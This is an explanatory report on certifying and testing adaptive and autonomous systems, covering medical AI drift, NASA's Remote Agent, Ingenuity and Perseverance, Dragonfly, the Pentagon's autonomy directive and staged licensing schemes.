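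Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. This can happen with a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose 100 patients have a pattern of symptoms that leads to sepsis in 40 of them if nobody intervenes. The alarm sounds for all 100, doctors treat them early, and only ten become septic. If the software learns from those records, it will estimate the risk at 10% instead of 40%. It may then stop sounding the alarm for the patients it had been helping.

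Testing on a fixed set of past patients might not reveal this loop, because the same treatment decisions may have affected their records. The maker has to account for what the doctors did, for example by recording who received early treatment. That can be difficult, because the doctors' reasons for choosing those patients may not appear in the data.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

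### When the patients or the equipment change

A change control plan governs the maker's changes to the device, but not changes in hospitals, patients or scanners, which could also affect its accuracy. In Fibresolve's own tests, specificity was 68% for scans with slices thinner than 1.5 mm, compared with more than 90% for the thicker slices that its label allows. The overall figure of 82% therefore depended on the mix of slice thicknesses. With the same software, a hospital that used only the thinnest slices might get about 320 false alarms per 1,000 patients without IPF, instead of the 180 expected from the overall figure. The subgroups were small, so the true gap could be narrower or wider.

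Other medical software has clearly lost accuracy over time or when moved between hospitals. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built models from American veterans' hospital records and followed them for nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated how high the risk was. A doctor who treated everyone above a fixed risk threshold would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

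The change can also be sudden. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm that the software company Epic had developed before the pandemic. The alarm was producing false alerts as Covid-19 changed which patients came to the hospital (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the same model on the hospital's earlier records. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and was much less accurate than Epic had reported. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital needs to do before use. If so, the figures understate how well a properly tuned model performs, but the reply also implies that results from one hospital may not hold at another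 without local adaptation. The FDA had not authorised this model as a device, so the study is evidence about medical prediction software in general and not about the agency's plans.

Recalls are a poorer guide to drift. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty had been recalled, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Problems found this early are more likely to come from faults that were there from the start than from drift. Drift may also never lead to a recall if nobody measures a device's performance after it is sold.

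The FDA expects makers to monitor devices as they change them, and its guidance suggests they could name a trigger for retraining, such as a measured shift in the data. The public summaries of radiology plans show what a maker is allowed to change, but the review of plans up to April 2026 found no mention of continuous monitoring or defined triggers in any of them. The confidential plans may include both.

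People disagree about how much monitoring to require. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the Paragon Institute, an American think tank, argues that the FDA should concentrate on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and rely on ordinary safety reporting for the rest. This would spare makers a lot of work that has little benefit. But it is hard to know which devices need only ordinary reporting, because a predictable device may become unpredictable as its patients change.

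Even a maker that detects a shift may not be able to respond quickly under its plan. Permission to retrain is useful only when the maker has enough new cases with known diagnoses for training and testing. In a pandemic, those would arrive after many patients had received wrong answers. If the device needed a kind of change that nobody had foreseen, the maker would also need a new submission.

### Small changes that add up

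A maker's updates can also degrade a device, even if each one passes its test. Suppose a device detects 55% of cases, each update lowers that rate by three percentage points, and the largest permitted drop is ten points. If the maker compares each version only with its predecessor, every version will pass a large enough test. After five updates, the device will detect 40% of cases.

Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated it in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Performance regularly deteriorated under approval rules that did not control the overall rate of mistaken approvals. Rules that controlled this rate prevented most of the deterioration and still allowed most of the useful changes.

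The FDA addresses this by requiring each version to be compared with the original as well as the latest version. In the example, the fourth update would be 12 points below the original and would fail, if an earlier update had not already failed. Imvaria's plan also keeps the absolute standards of the first authorisation, and its second version can only be compared with the original. However, the public summary refers to comparison with "the prior version", so that document alone does not make clear which version a third or fourth update would have to match.

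The standard of comparison can also change. Most AI devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. By law, the maker of a new product must compare it with the predicate as it was before any changes under a plan. But if the predicate's maker later gets FDA clearance for the modified version through a new submission, that version can become a predicate itself. The agency says it does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, although it will want to know how the device now performs. Whether it detects accumulated losses in performance then depends on how closely it looks.

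An overall comparison can hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose one in ten patients with a disease has a rare form of it, and an update lowers the device's sensitivity for that form from 50% to zero. Overall sensitivity falls by only five points, within a ten-point margin. Imvaria examined subgroups for its second version, but many were too small to reveal anything but a gross failure.

Repeatedly testing new versions on the same patients also makes it more likely that an inferior model will pass. A non-inferiority test at the usual 5% level will wrongly pass a model that is exactly ten points worse about one time in 20. If a maker tried 14 such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 51%. Models tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors, so the real chance would usually be lower, but it still rises with every attempt.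 A regulator can limit this risk by having the maker report every version it tested, including those it never released, and replace some of the test patients from time to time.

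## Spacecraft that cannot be tried at their destination

In the iLet trial, 219 people used an adaptive device at home while researchers tracked how it dosed them. Spacecraft engineers cannot run an equivalent trial, because their machine first operates in its real environment during the mission.

NASA can accept this risk because a robotic probe has no passengers and there are no bystanders where it is going, so a failure there would mean losing money, years of work and scientific results. (Launch is different, since a rocket can hurt people on the ground.) The mission's own managers and review boards decide whether the software is good enough. *NASA's Mars Helicopter Completes Flight Tests* (2019), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, refers to "certifying" a helicopter for Mars, but no independent third party attested to anything. "Certifying" here means approval to fly, which an organisation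 gives itself at its own risk.

### An AI program in charge of Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and it worked out the commands itself.

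*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the Remote Agent software controlled the DS1 spacecraft. A planner drew up a schedule, and an executive turned each activity into commands. A diagnostic component compared the spacecraft's responses with a model of how its parts should behave, and recommended a repair if something had failed. If the executive could not carry out or repair the plan, it tried to put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner. Remote Agent did not learn, but it could produce command sequences that nobody had tested, so certifying it raises much the same problem as certifying a system that does learn.

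The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test rigs, which combined a flight computer with spare spacecraft hardware. It therefore ran most of its tests on less realistic simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time. These tests covered hundreds of variations in goals and faults and exposed more than 800 bugs in six months. The team ran the six most likely or most serious failure scenarios on a more realistic simulator, and used the best rigs mainly to test the expected mission.

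The team chose planner tests by pairwise testing, the shortcut described earlier for car scenarios, and missed faults for the reasons given there. One planning failure depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session and the length of a turn. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour. Late in the project, they worked out by hand the 25 moments at which the structure of a plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. These tests found two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure for that case and went ahead.

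As the flight approached, engineers increasingly left known bugs unfixed. A change control board rejected 18 of 66 proposed fixes, including six of the last ten. Each fix would have altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and they had no time to repeat all the tests. It was often safer to keep the bug and restrict the experiment so that the bug would not appear.

The mission's main protection was that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch Remote Agent off. This resembles the fallback in a monitor-and-fallback design, but here the fallback's task was easy because a probe coasting through empty space can usually wait while people on Earth work out what to do.

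Waiting in safe mode still takes time from a mission. On 6 May, before the Remote Agent experiment began, an unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into this mode, in which a spacecraft cuts its activity to the essentials and waits for instructions. Recovery took about a week. The mission also needed time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, so the experiment was cut from three weeks to one. The team skipped a cautious 12-hour trial, in which Remote Agent would have followed a plan made on the ground, and went straight to a two-day test.

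### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. It planned its activities, photographed asteroids and made a new plan when engineers simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. About 20 hours into the test, controllers noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was healthy, but Remote Agent's executive was stuck, and controllers ended the test with about 70% of its objectives met.

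The cause was a deadlock between two tasks in the executive, each of which sent signals that the other needed. A task checked for new signals before going to sleep, but if one arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it and slept anyway. The other task then waited indefinitely for a reply. The standard fix is to make the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step.

A NASA group had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group applied model checking, the exhaustive search mentioned earlier for flight controllers, to a simplified model of the program. The search found five errors, four of them caused by unexpected timing between tasks. Each run took at most 20 seconds, but building the simplified model had taken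 about 12 person-weeks.

The group did not extend this work to the rest of the executive, because it was evaluating the technique and the code that later failed had not been written. After the flight, the group tried to find the fault without being told where it was. A front-end team picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and other members modelled them and found the deadlock within a weekend. The experiment is good evidence that model checking can find such faults, though the front-end team knew that the failure involved communication between two processes and recognised the pattern from 1997.

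The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. By the arithmetic used earlier for test miles, 300 hours without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates worse than one failure in 100 hours. A fault at that rate would have an 18% chance of appearing in the first 20 hours of flight. The tests would therefore have given weak assurance even if flight conditions had been identical. Conditions probably differed, since task timing, as Havelund and colleagues point out, is very sensitive to whatever else the computer is doing.

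The Remote Agent team wrote a fix for the deadlock within days, but managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. They instead approved a new six-hour test with the bug still in place, judging from the ground tests that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. That reasoning is questionable, since the flight had just shown that the ground tests could be misleading. One deadlock in 20 hours suggests, very roughly, a one-in-four chance of another in six hours. But the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the deadlock did recur, and controllers could still switch Remote Agent off.

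The six-hour test met the remaining objectives despite another unexpected problem. Supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. Its estimate of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, but this did no harm.

### A piece of Mars in a vacuum chamber

Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter, landed on Mars in February 2021 attached to the Perseverance rover. Its designers had to show that it could fly in air about 1% as dense as Earth's. Lift is proportional to air density and to the square of rotor speed, and Mars has about a third of Earth's gravity, so the same rotor would have to turn almost six times as fast (√(0.33/0.01)) to lift the same machine as it would on Earth.

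Engineers could check this prediction because it depended on a few physical quantities they could reproduce. JPL pumped the air out of a chamber 7.6 m wide and replaced it with thin carbon dioxide. A motorised line pulled up on the helicopter to offset two-thirds of its weight. Before launch, a close copy logged more than 75 minutes of flight, and the helicopter that went to Mars flew for a total of one minute, 5 cm above the chamber floor. The team also tested whether the helicopter could survive nights as cold as −90°C.

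The test chamber was too small for Ingenuity to fly forward freely, so engineers used arrays of fans to imitate the airflow. The chamber also could not reproduce what the helicopter's camera would see from 10 m above an unfamiliar part of Mars. Ingenuity's project manager, quoted by Pasadena Now during later rotor tests, said that Mars offers conditions "you could never truly re-create here on Earth".

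Ingenuity needed a camera to navigate because Mars has no satellite navigation. The helicopter estimated its motion by combining accelerations and rotations from an inertial sensor, height from an altimeter, and the movement of rocks and other features across the camera's view, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025). To calculate speed from movement in the image, the software assumed that the features lay on a roughly flat surface of known slope. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter* says that engineers chose the first airfield for this reason and kept the first four flights inside it.

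### From five flights to 72

NASA planned up to five flights of its Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, in about a month. On the first, on 19 April 2021, Ingenuity rose 3 m, hovered for 30 seconds and landed (The Planetary Society's *Ingenuity, NASA’s Mars Helicopter*). The second was to be slightly higher and longer, and later flights were to go farther. Engineers on Earth planned each manoeuvre and studied the data from each flight before allowing the next.

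This staged release of autonomy provided the demonstration that tests in the chamber could not. It was possible because Ingenuity could wait safely on the ground for days, recharging its battery from its solar panel, while people decided whether to fly again.

The team went well beyond its original plan, flying Ingenuity 72 times from 48 airfields over almost three years and upgrading the software so the helicopter could choose landing sites, according to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024). Ingenuity also kept flying after a sensor failed. Each success gave the team reason to try something slightly harder, but it mostly did so over ground with plenty of features to track.

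In December 2023, Flight 70 took Ingenuity over the widest stretch of smooth sand it had yet encountered. SpaceNews reports that the navigation system began to perform poorly on that flight and triggered an emergency landing on the next. Ingenuity touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what it was designed for, and appeared undamaged. Since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, it had survived 25 times the sideways energy it was designed for, though it may have had hidden damage.

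On 18 January 2024, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity made a short vertical hop, Flight 72, to determine its location. It climbed to 12 m and began descending 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, its camera could no longer find enough features to track, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). By 32 seconds into the flight, the helicopter was on the ground with its rotor blades broken.

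The inertial sensor could not have covered the gap for long. In Martian gravity, misjudging the helicopter's tilt by about two-thirds of a degree would cause an acceleration error of about 0.04 m/s², which is enough to build up a speed error of 0.5 m/s in 12 seconds. A person on Earth could not have helped either, because a radio signal takes about 12 minutes to travel the average distance between the two planets.

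Investigators think that Ingenuity most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways, and that the sudden tilt overloaded its spinning blades. They cannot rule out that the blades broke just before landing, because of wear similar to metal fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71. They are more confident that the root cause was terrain with few visible features, perhaps combined with steep slopes.

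This failure was not a complete surprise. Before the first flight, the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, had worried that it might lose track of where it was. The designers had also built the system for flat, pebbly ground, so the sand ripples were outside its design conditions. By then the mission had met its original goals many times over, and The Space Review recounts that the team preferred to keep pushing the helicopter rather than stop flying it. That was a reasonable choice for a team risking its own helicopter, but an airline could not make the same choice for its passengers.

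Ingenuity could wait safely on the ground, but it needed accurate navigation to land. A monitor could have detected the loss of visual features and triggered a landing, as happened on Flight 71, but that would not have made the landing safe. The investigators recommended navigation that can handle featureless terrain. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) develops a method that does not assume flat ground, for a proposed larger helicopter. This would help over cliffs and craters, but the method still depends on the camera having visible features to track.

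### A rover that can stop

Perseverance has had an easier task, because it can stop almost anywhere and wait. Planners on Earth set its general route, and its navigation software checks up to 15 m ahead for hazards and picks a path around them.

NASA increased Perseverance's use of self-driving in stages. The rover covered nearly 5 km in its first 13 months. In March 2022 the team began a campaign to cross more than 5 km quickly, relying on self-driving wherever it could (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). Over the rover's first Martian year (almost two Earth years), the software evaluated the ground for 88% of the 17.7 km driven (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*). The previous record for distance evaluated this way was 2.4 km, set by the Opportunity rover over 14 years.

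Perseverance's longest drive in one Martian day was 411.7 m, on 19 June 2025 (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025)). A year later, its total distance passed 42 km. These drives are substantial evidence about driving in and around one crater on Mars, but weaker evidence about how often the software would choose a dangerous path if the rover could not stop, since stopping turns many mistakes into delays.

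Perseverance's longest drive without human review, 699.9 m over three days, ended because the rover's position had become too uncertain, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. If its position estimate drifted by 2% of the distance driven, for example, it could be 14 m off after 700 m and would have to stay at least 14 m from any hazard located only on a map. As the error grows, the rover eventually has no safe route between hazards and has to wait for people to locate it. JPL has since developed software that lets the rover find its own position, which should allow longer drives but also removes an occasion for people to check on it.

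In December 2025, NASA also tried automating the route planners' work. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, analyzed orbital images and slope data and produced a route for Perseverance as a series of waypoints. NASA says the team used Anthropic's Claude models and that human planners had no input. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

These drives involved less autonomy than "AI-planned" might suggest. The model ran on Earth, and its route was fixed before the rover moved. On Mars, the rover's own software still chose the detailed path. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. This could show that the commands suited the flight software but, for the reasons given earlier about simulated cars, not that the model had recognised every patch of soft sand.

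The rover's track closely followed the planned route on 10 December, which suggests that the plan was sensible. But two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row.

### Dragonfly and the flight that cannot wait

Dragonfly, a car-sized rotorcraft for Saturn's moon Titan, will have to fly without help from Earth, because radio signals take more than an hour to arrive. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is building it for NASA. The launch is due in July 2028, and the voyage will take six years (Johns Hopkins APL, 2026).

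Lift is not the main difficulty for NASA's Dragonfly rotorcraft on Titan. Titan's air is more than four times as dense as Earth's, because its pressure is about 1.5 times as high and its temperature is around −179°C, and gravity is only about a seventh as strong. The same rotor could therefore hold up the same machine at less than a fifth of the speed it would need on Earth. *NASA's Dragonfly rotorcraft advances through key development and test milestones* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) reports that engineers have tested a full-scale rotor system in a NASA wind tunnel under simulated Titan conditions.

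Other tests each supply part of a larger model. Johns Hopkins APL's *NASA’s Dragonfly Clears Key Tests as Titan Rotorcraft Takes Shape* (2026) describes how engineers pressurised the outer structure and measured how much gas leaked. The test gave them a leak rate for the thermal model that predicts whether Dragonfly will stay warm on Titan, which the test did not show directly. In another test, they hung the structure from bungee cords, with dummy weights in place of the instruments and electronics, and measured how vibration from the rotor positions reached important sensors.

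This approach works well where engineers understand how the parts combine, but it can miss faults that arise between parts, such as the Remote Agent deadlock. Engineers therefore also need to test the assembled vehicle. APL began installing the rotorcraft's wiring and equipment in July 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that integration and testing there will continue into early 2027, followed by system-level tests at Lockheed Martin and final environmental tests back at APL. As of October 2026, engineers have yet to gather most of the evidence about the complete rotorcraft.

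APL's July update covers the structure and the antenna and gives no results for navigation or landing. Engineers can test cameras and landing software over deserts on Earth and simulate Titan's air separately, but they have to assume that the results still hold when the two are combined. They also have to make assumptions about the ground, because Dragonfly's destinations include dune fields that no spacecraft has photographed from flying height. If those dunes are as featureless as the sand ripples Ingenuity flew over, a navigation system that relied only on tracking features could fail as Ingenuity's did.

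Dragonfly will be able to wait on Titan's surface because its nuclear power source does not depend on the dim sunlight there. Whenever it is stationary, it will raise its main antenna to contact Earth. The team can therefore begin with short flights and study the results of each before planning the next, as Ingenuity's team did.

When it arrives at Titan, Dragonfly will leave its protective shell in mid-air and fly itself down to a site it has not surveyed. A signal to Earth and the reply would take more than two hours, and Dragonfly cannot hover that long, so it must land safely on its first flight there without waiting for instructions.

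## Military systems, realistic tests and licences granted in stages

Unlike Dragonfly on Titan, a weapon has to work against people who want it to fail and who will change their methods once they have seen it in action. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, requires its testers to account for this.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

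Engineers must verify the weapon's hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or consult the operator. Testers can check this second requirement without knowing which target the weapon will choose, because the requirement sets bounds on the weapon's behaviour.

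The 2012 version of the directive said "ensure" where the current one says "provide sufficient confidence". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the current wording a softer requirement in an annotated copy of the directive. The current wording is also more realistic, since no test can ensure that a weapon will withstand countermeasures nobody has invented yet.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into one of a few exempt categories. One exemption covers weapons that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements.

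Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review in the 2012 version of the directive. In January 2023 a defence official declined to say whether any had. There is therefore no public example of the evidence that the reviewers consider sufficient.

### Testing a weapon again after a change

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, its developers must test any later change to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states", each of which needs its own tests. For example, a drone might search for a target, track it and then attack. If an update lets the drone wait on the ground, testers have to examine the waiting state. If the update also lets it go straight from waiting to attacking, they may have to repeat the operational tests on the whole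 system.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The armed services must also watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, so a weapon may need new tests even if nobody has altered it.

The directive is less clear about a weapon that alters itself. It defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so every adjustment to a learned parameter could count as a new state, and testers could never examine them all. It sets no threshold for how much a weapon may learn before it needs retesting. It does require tests showing that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data, a requirement that suits a frozen model with frequent updates better than online learning.

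If an opponent introduces a new countermeasure every four weeks, and reprogramming and retesting the system take six, the approved version will always be out of date. Commanders then have to choose between a tested version that the opponent can beat and an untested one that might be better.

### The directive and the test office since 2025

A revision of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

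*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

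The 2023 directive gives much of the checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the organisations that develop and buy weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons have met them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The directive still assigns it the same duties, so fewer people would have to assess a growing number of autonomous weapons.

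Some of this testing may move to a new command. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Such a command would know how its forces intended to use a drone, which would help it design realistic tests. But it would also be judging systems it was set up to introduce quickly.

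### Why testers cannot sample an opponent

Testers can sample the weather because it does not react to the drone. If it rains on one day in ten this year, it will probably rain about as often next year, however badly the drone flies in rain. But an opponent who discovers that weakness will attack when it rains.

A drone might face 20 possible countermeasures, failing 2% of the time against 19 of them and 90% of the time against the last, a particular kind of decoy. Testers who try all 20 equally often will measure a failure rate of 6.4%. An opponent who notices that the decoy works will use nothing else, and the rate will rise to 90%. Random sampling estimates the average failure rate over the conditions tested, but an intelligent opponent pushes the system towards the worst condition they can find and have the resources to create.

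Testers can look for that condition by using a red team, a group that plays the opponent. If the red team finds a weakness, the developer knows what to fix. If it finds none, the calculation used earlier for failure-free miles does not apply, because a hundred failed attacks by one team are not a random sample of what other people will try over several years, perhaps after taking apart a captured drone.

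Making the drone less repeatable can make its failure rate lower and easier to predict. Suppose it can guide itself by radar or by heat. Jamming defeats the radar 80% of the time and flares defeat the heat sensor equally often, but each sensor fails only 5% of the time against the other countermeasure. If the drone always uses radar, the opponent will always jam it, and it will fail 80% of the time. If it picks a sensor at random for each flight, with equal probability, it will fail 42.5% of the time whichever countermeasure the opponent uses, although its choice on any one flight is harder to predict. This works only for these two countermeasures, and smoke that blocked both sensors would defeat it.

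Learning gives an opponent another way to attack. They could put out decoys until a drone learned to ignore them, then disguise real missile launchers as decoys. Testing the learning method on data that no opponent had manipulated would not reveal this weakness.

### Licensing a machine like a driver

If no test can cover everything an opponent or an unfamiliar place might present, an authority could start by permitting only the uses for which it has evidence. Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, developed this idea in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016). They compared it to a driving licence, which allows someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, with a separate licence required for a bus. The authority looks at the applicant's age, training, road test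 and record, and decides whether the evidence is good enough for that permission, without claiming to have proved that the person will drive safely.

A machine's licence would likewise specify its missions, its surroundings and how people will supervise it. The developer supports the application with dependability cases, which extend assurance cases beyond safety to security, reliability and performance. In one case, the developer might claim that a drone will not hit obstacles, which would depend on a narrower claim that the drone can detect buildings in flight. The evidence can include mathematical proofs, test results, approvals of related claims and the drone's operating history.

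Developers start collecting this evidence while they are still building the system. At each stage they score its behaviour against a standard of good behaviour. Tate and colleagues call the standard and the scoring method together a normative oracle. This partly solves the earlier problem that testers have no reference for the correct output of a system that learns. Testers may struggle to work out the best route across rough ground, but they can easily see that a vehicle has got stuck. Scoring a weapon in hindsight is harder, because its operators may not know for weeks, if ever, whether the building it hit was military.

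Developers can also build an oracle into the finished system as a runtime monitor, but the monitor then needs checking too. On the Boeing 787, software that detected misaligned data packets from a transponder became part of the routine for correcting them. Nobody set a standard for that routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

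Tate and colleagues illustrate the sequence of licences with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flights and has trouble with high winds and tall obstacles. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow stronger winds or tall obstacles, but not both, and only the final one would allow general use. The authority could also license different degrees of human control separately, starting with close control by an operator.

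The services could begin using the drone as soon as its limited licence was useful to them, and data from those flights would support an application for a wider one. This resembles how NASA extended Ingenuity's flights, except that the authority would write down the limits of each stage. The last step still needs its own tests, because a drone that copes with wind over open ground and with buildings in calm air may fail when gusts swirl between buildings.

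A drone that learns would have to renew its licence, either at set intervals or when its behaviour changed. The new licence could be wider or narrower than the old one, and if it were narrower, the operator might reset the drone to the version that first entered service. A growing mismatch between the drone's decisions and the oracle's could trigger a recall. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues call for a "continuous-certification process" for most learning systems.

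Renewal could require a lot of testing if each drone learned separately. With 500 drones and 20 hours of tests for each, one round of renewals would take 10,000 hours. If the drones shared what they learned, only one version would need testing, but a mistake would then spread to the whole fleet. Tate and colleagues concluded that progress in testing was "insufficient to support fielding of autonomous systems that have learning capability".

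### Updating a bound as flight data arrive

The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London made a similar proposal for civilian systems in 2017, using drug approval as their model. A new drug goes first to a small number of people under close observation, then to larger groups, and doctors continue to report problems after it goes on sale.

Danks later helped to develop the idea in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022), which proposed certifying pairs of uses and contexts, such as delivering parcels in suburbs, and revising the list as evidence accumulates. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory and helps engineers build a mathematical model of the system. In transitional testing, they try the system in realistic simulations or at controlled outdoor sites and look for conditions in which it fails. Confirmatory testing allows the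 certified uses with close monitoring but no further restrictions. After an unexpected result at any stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for systems that learn, because they may change between trials. A pill tested on 3,000 people has the same ingredients as one tested on 30, so the evidence from both trials can be combined.

Bakirtzis and colleagues apply their method to a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it must land where it is and wait. The drone fails if it and the robot end up in the same place. Let *p*₁ be the probability of losing the connection and *p*₂ the probability of getting it back at each time step. The designers at first know neither value but assume they are equal, since both depend on signal strength. Under that assumption, the drone's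 best plan succeeds at least about 93% of the time in the model.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a bound can exist when the values are unknown. Suppose a delivery consists of ten hops, and after each one the drone has a probability *p*₁ of losing its connection and landing. It then waits 1/*p*₂ steps on average. At each step there is a 1% chance that the robot is in the same place. The average number of encounters per delivery is

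10 × *p*₁ × (1/*p*₂) × 0.01 = 0.1 × *p*₁/*p*₂

This is an upper bound on the probability of at least one collision. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, they cancel and the bound is 10%.

In the example by Bakirtzis and colleagues, later testing might show that the two probabilities differ. The designers would then return to the model and calculate the chance of success for each combination of values. In the simplified version, if records show that *p*₂ is 0.2, the bound becomes half of *p*₁, and flight data can reduce it.

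| Flight data | Highest *p*₁ consistent with the data, at 95% confidence | Bound on collisions per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| Suburb: 2 lost connections in 100 hops | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Suburb: 20 lost connections in 1,000 hops | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| City: 20 lost connections in 100 hops | 28% | 14% |

An authority willing to accept 2% could license the drone for suburbs after 1,000 hops, but not for the city. The rate of lost connections in the suburb was the same after 100 hops as after 1,000, and the bound fell only because more data had ruled out higher rates.

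The authority should decide in advance when it will look at the data. A developer who recalculates after every flight and applies as soon as the bound drops below 2% has many chances to benefit from a lucky run, so the true confidence is lower than 95%.

Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest limiting their drone to places where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. Their suburb might already meet this limit, while a city might need more signal towers or a drone with a better radio. Another solution is to let the drone land on rooftops, which the robot cannot reach, and cross between them only when it is safe. The drone then avoids a collision whatever the values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, though it may wait so long that its battery runs low.

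For a military drone, this last kind of guarantee would be much more valuable than the flight data, because an opponent with a jammer can raise *p*₁ to almost 100% at any time, whatever it was on the previous 1,000 hops. A plan that is safe for every value of *p*₁ would still be safe, although the drone might never deliver anything.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

An assurance case can be updated in a similar way. Bakirtzis and colleagues list this as another way to carry out dynamic certification, and Asaadi, Denney and colleagues proposed "dynamic assurance cases" in 2020. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case and track those indicators in service.

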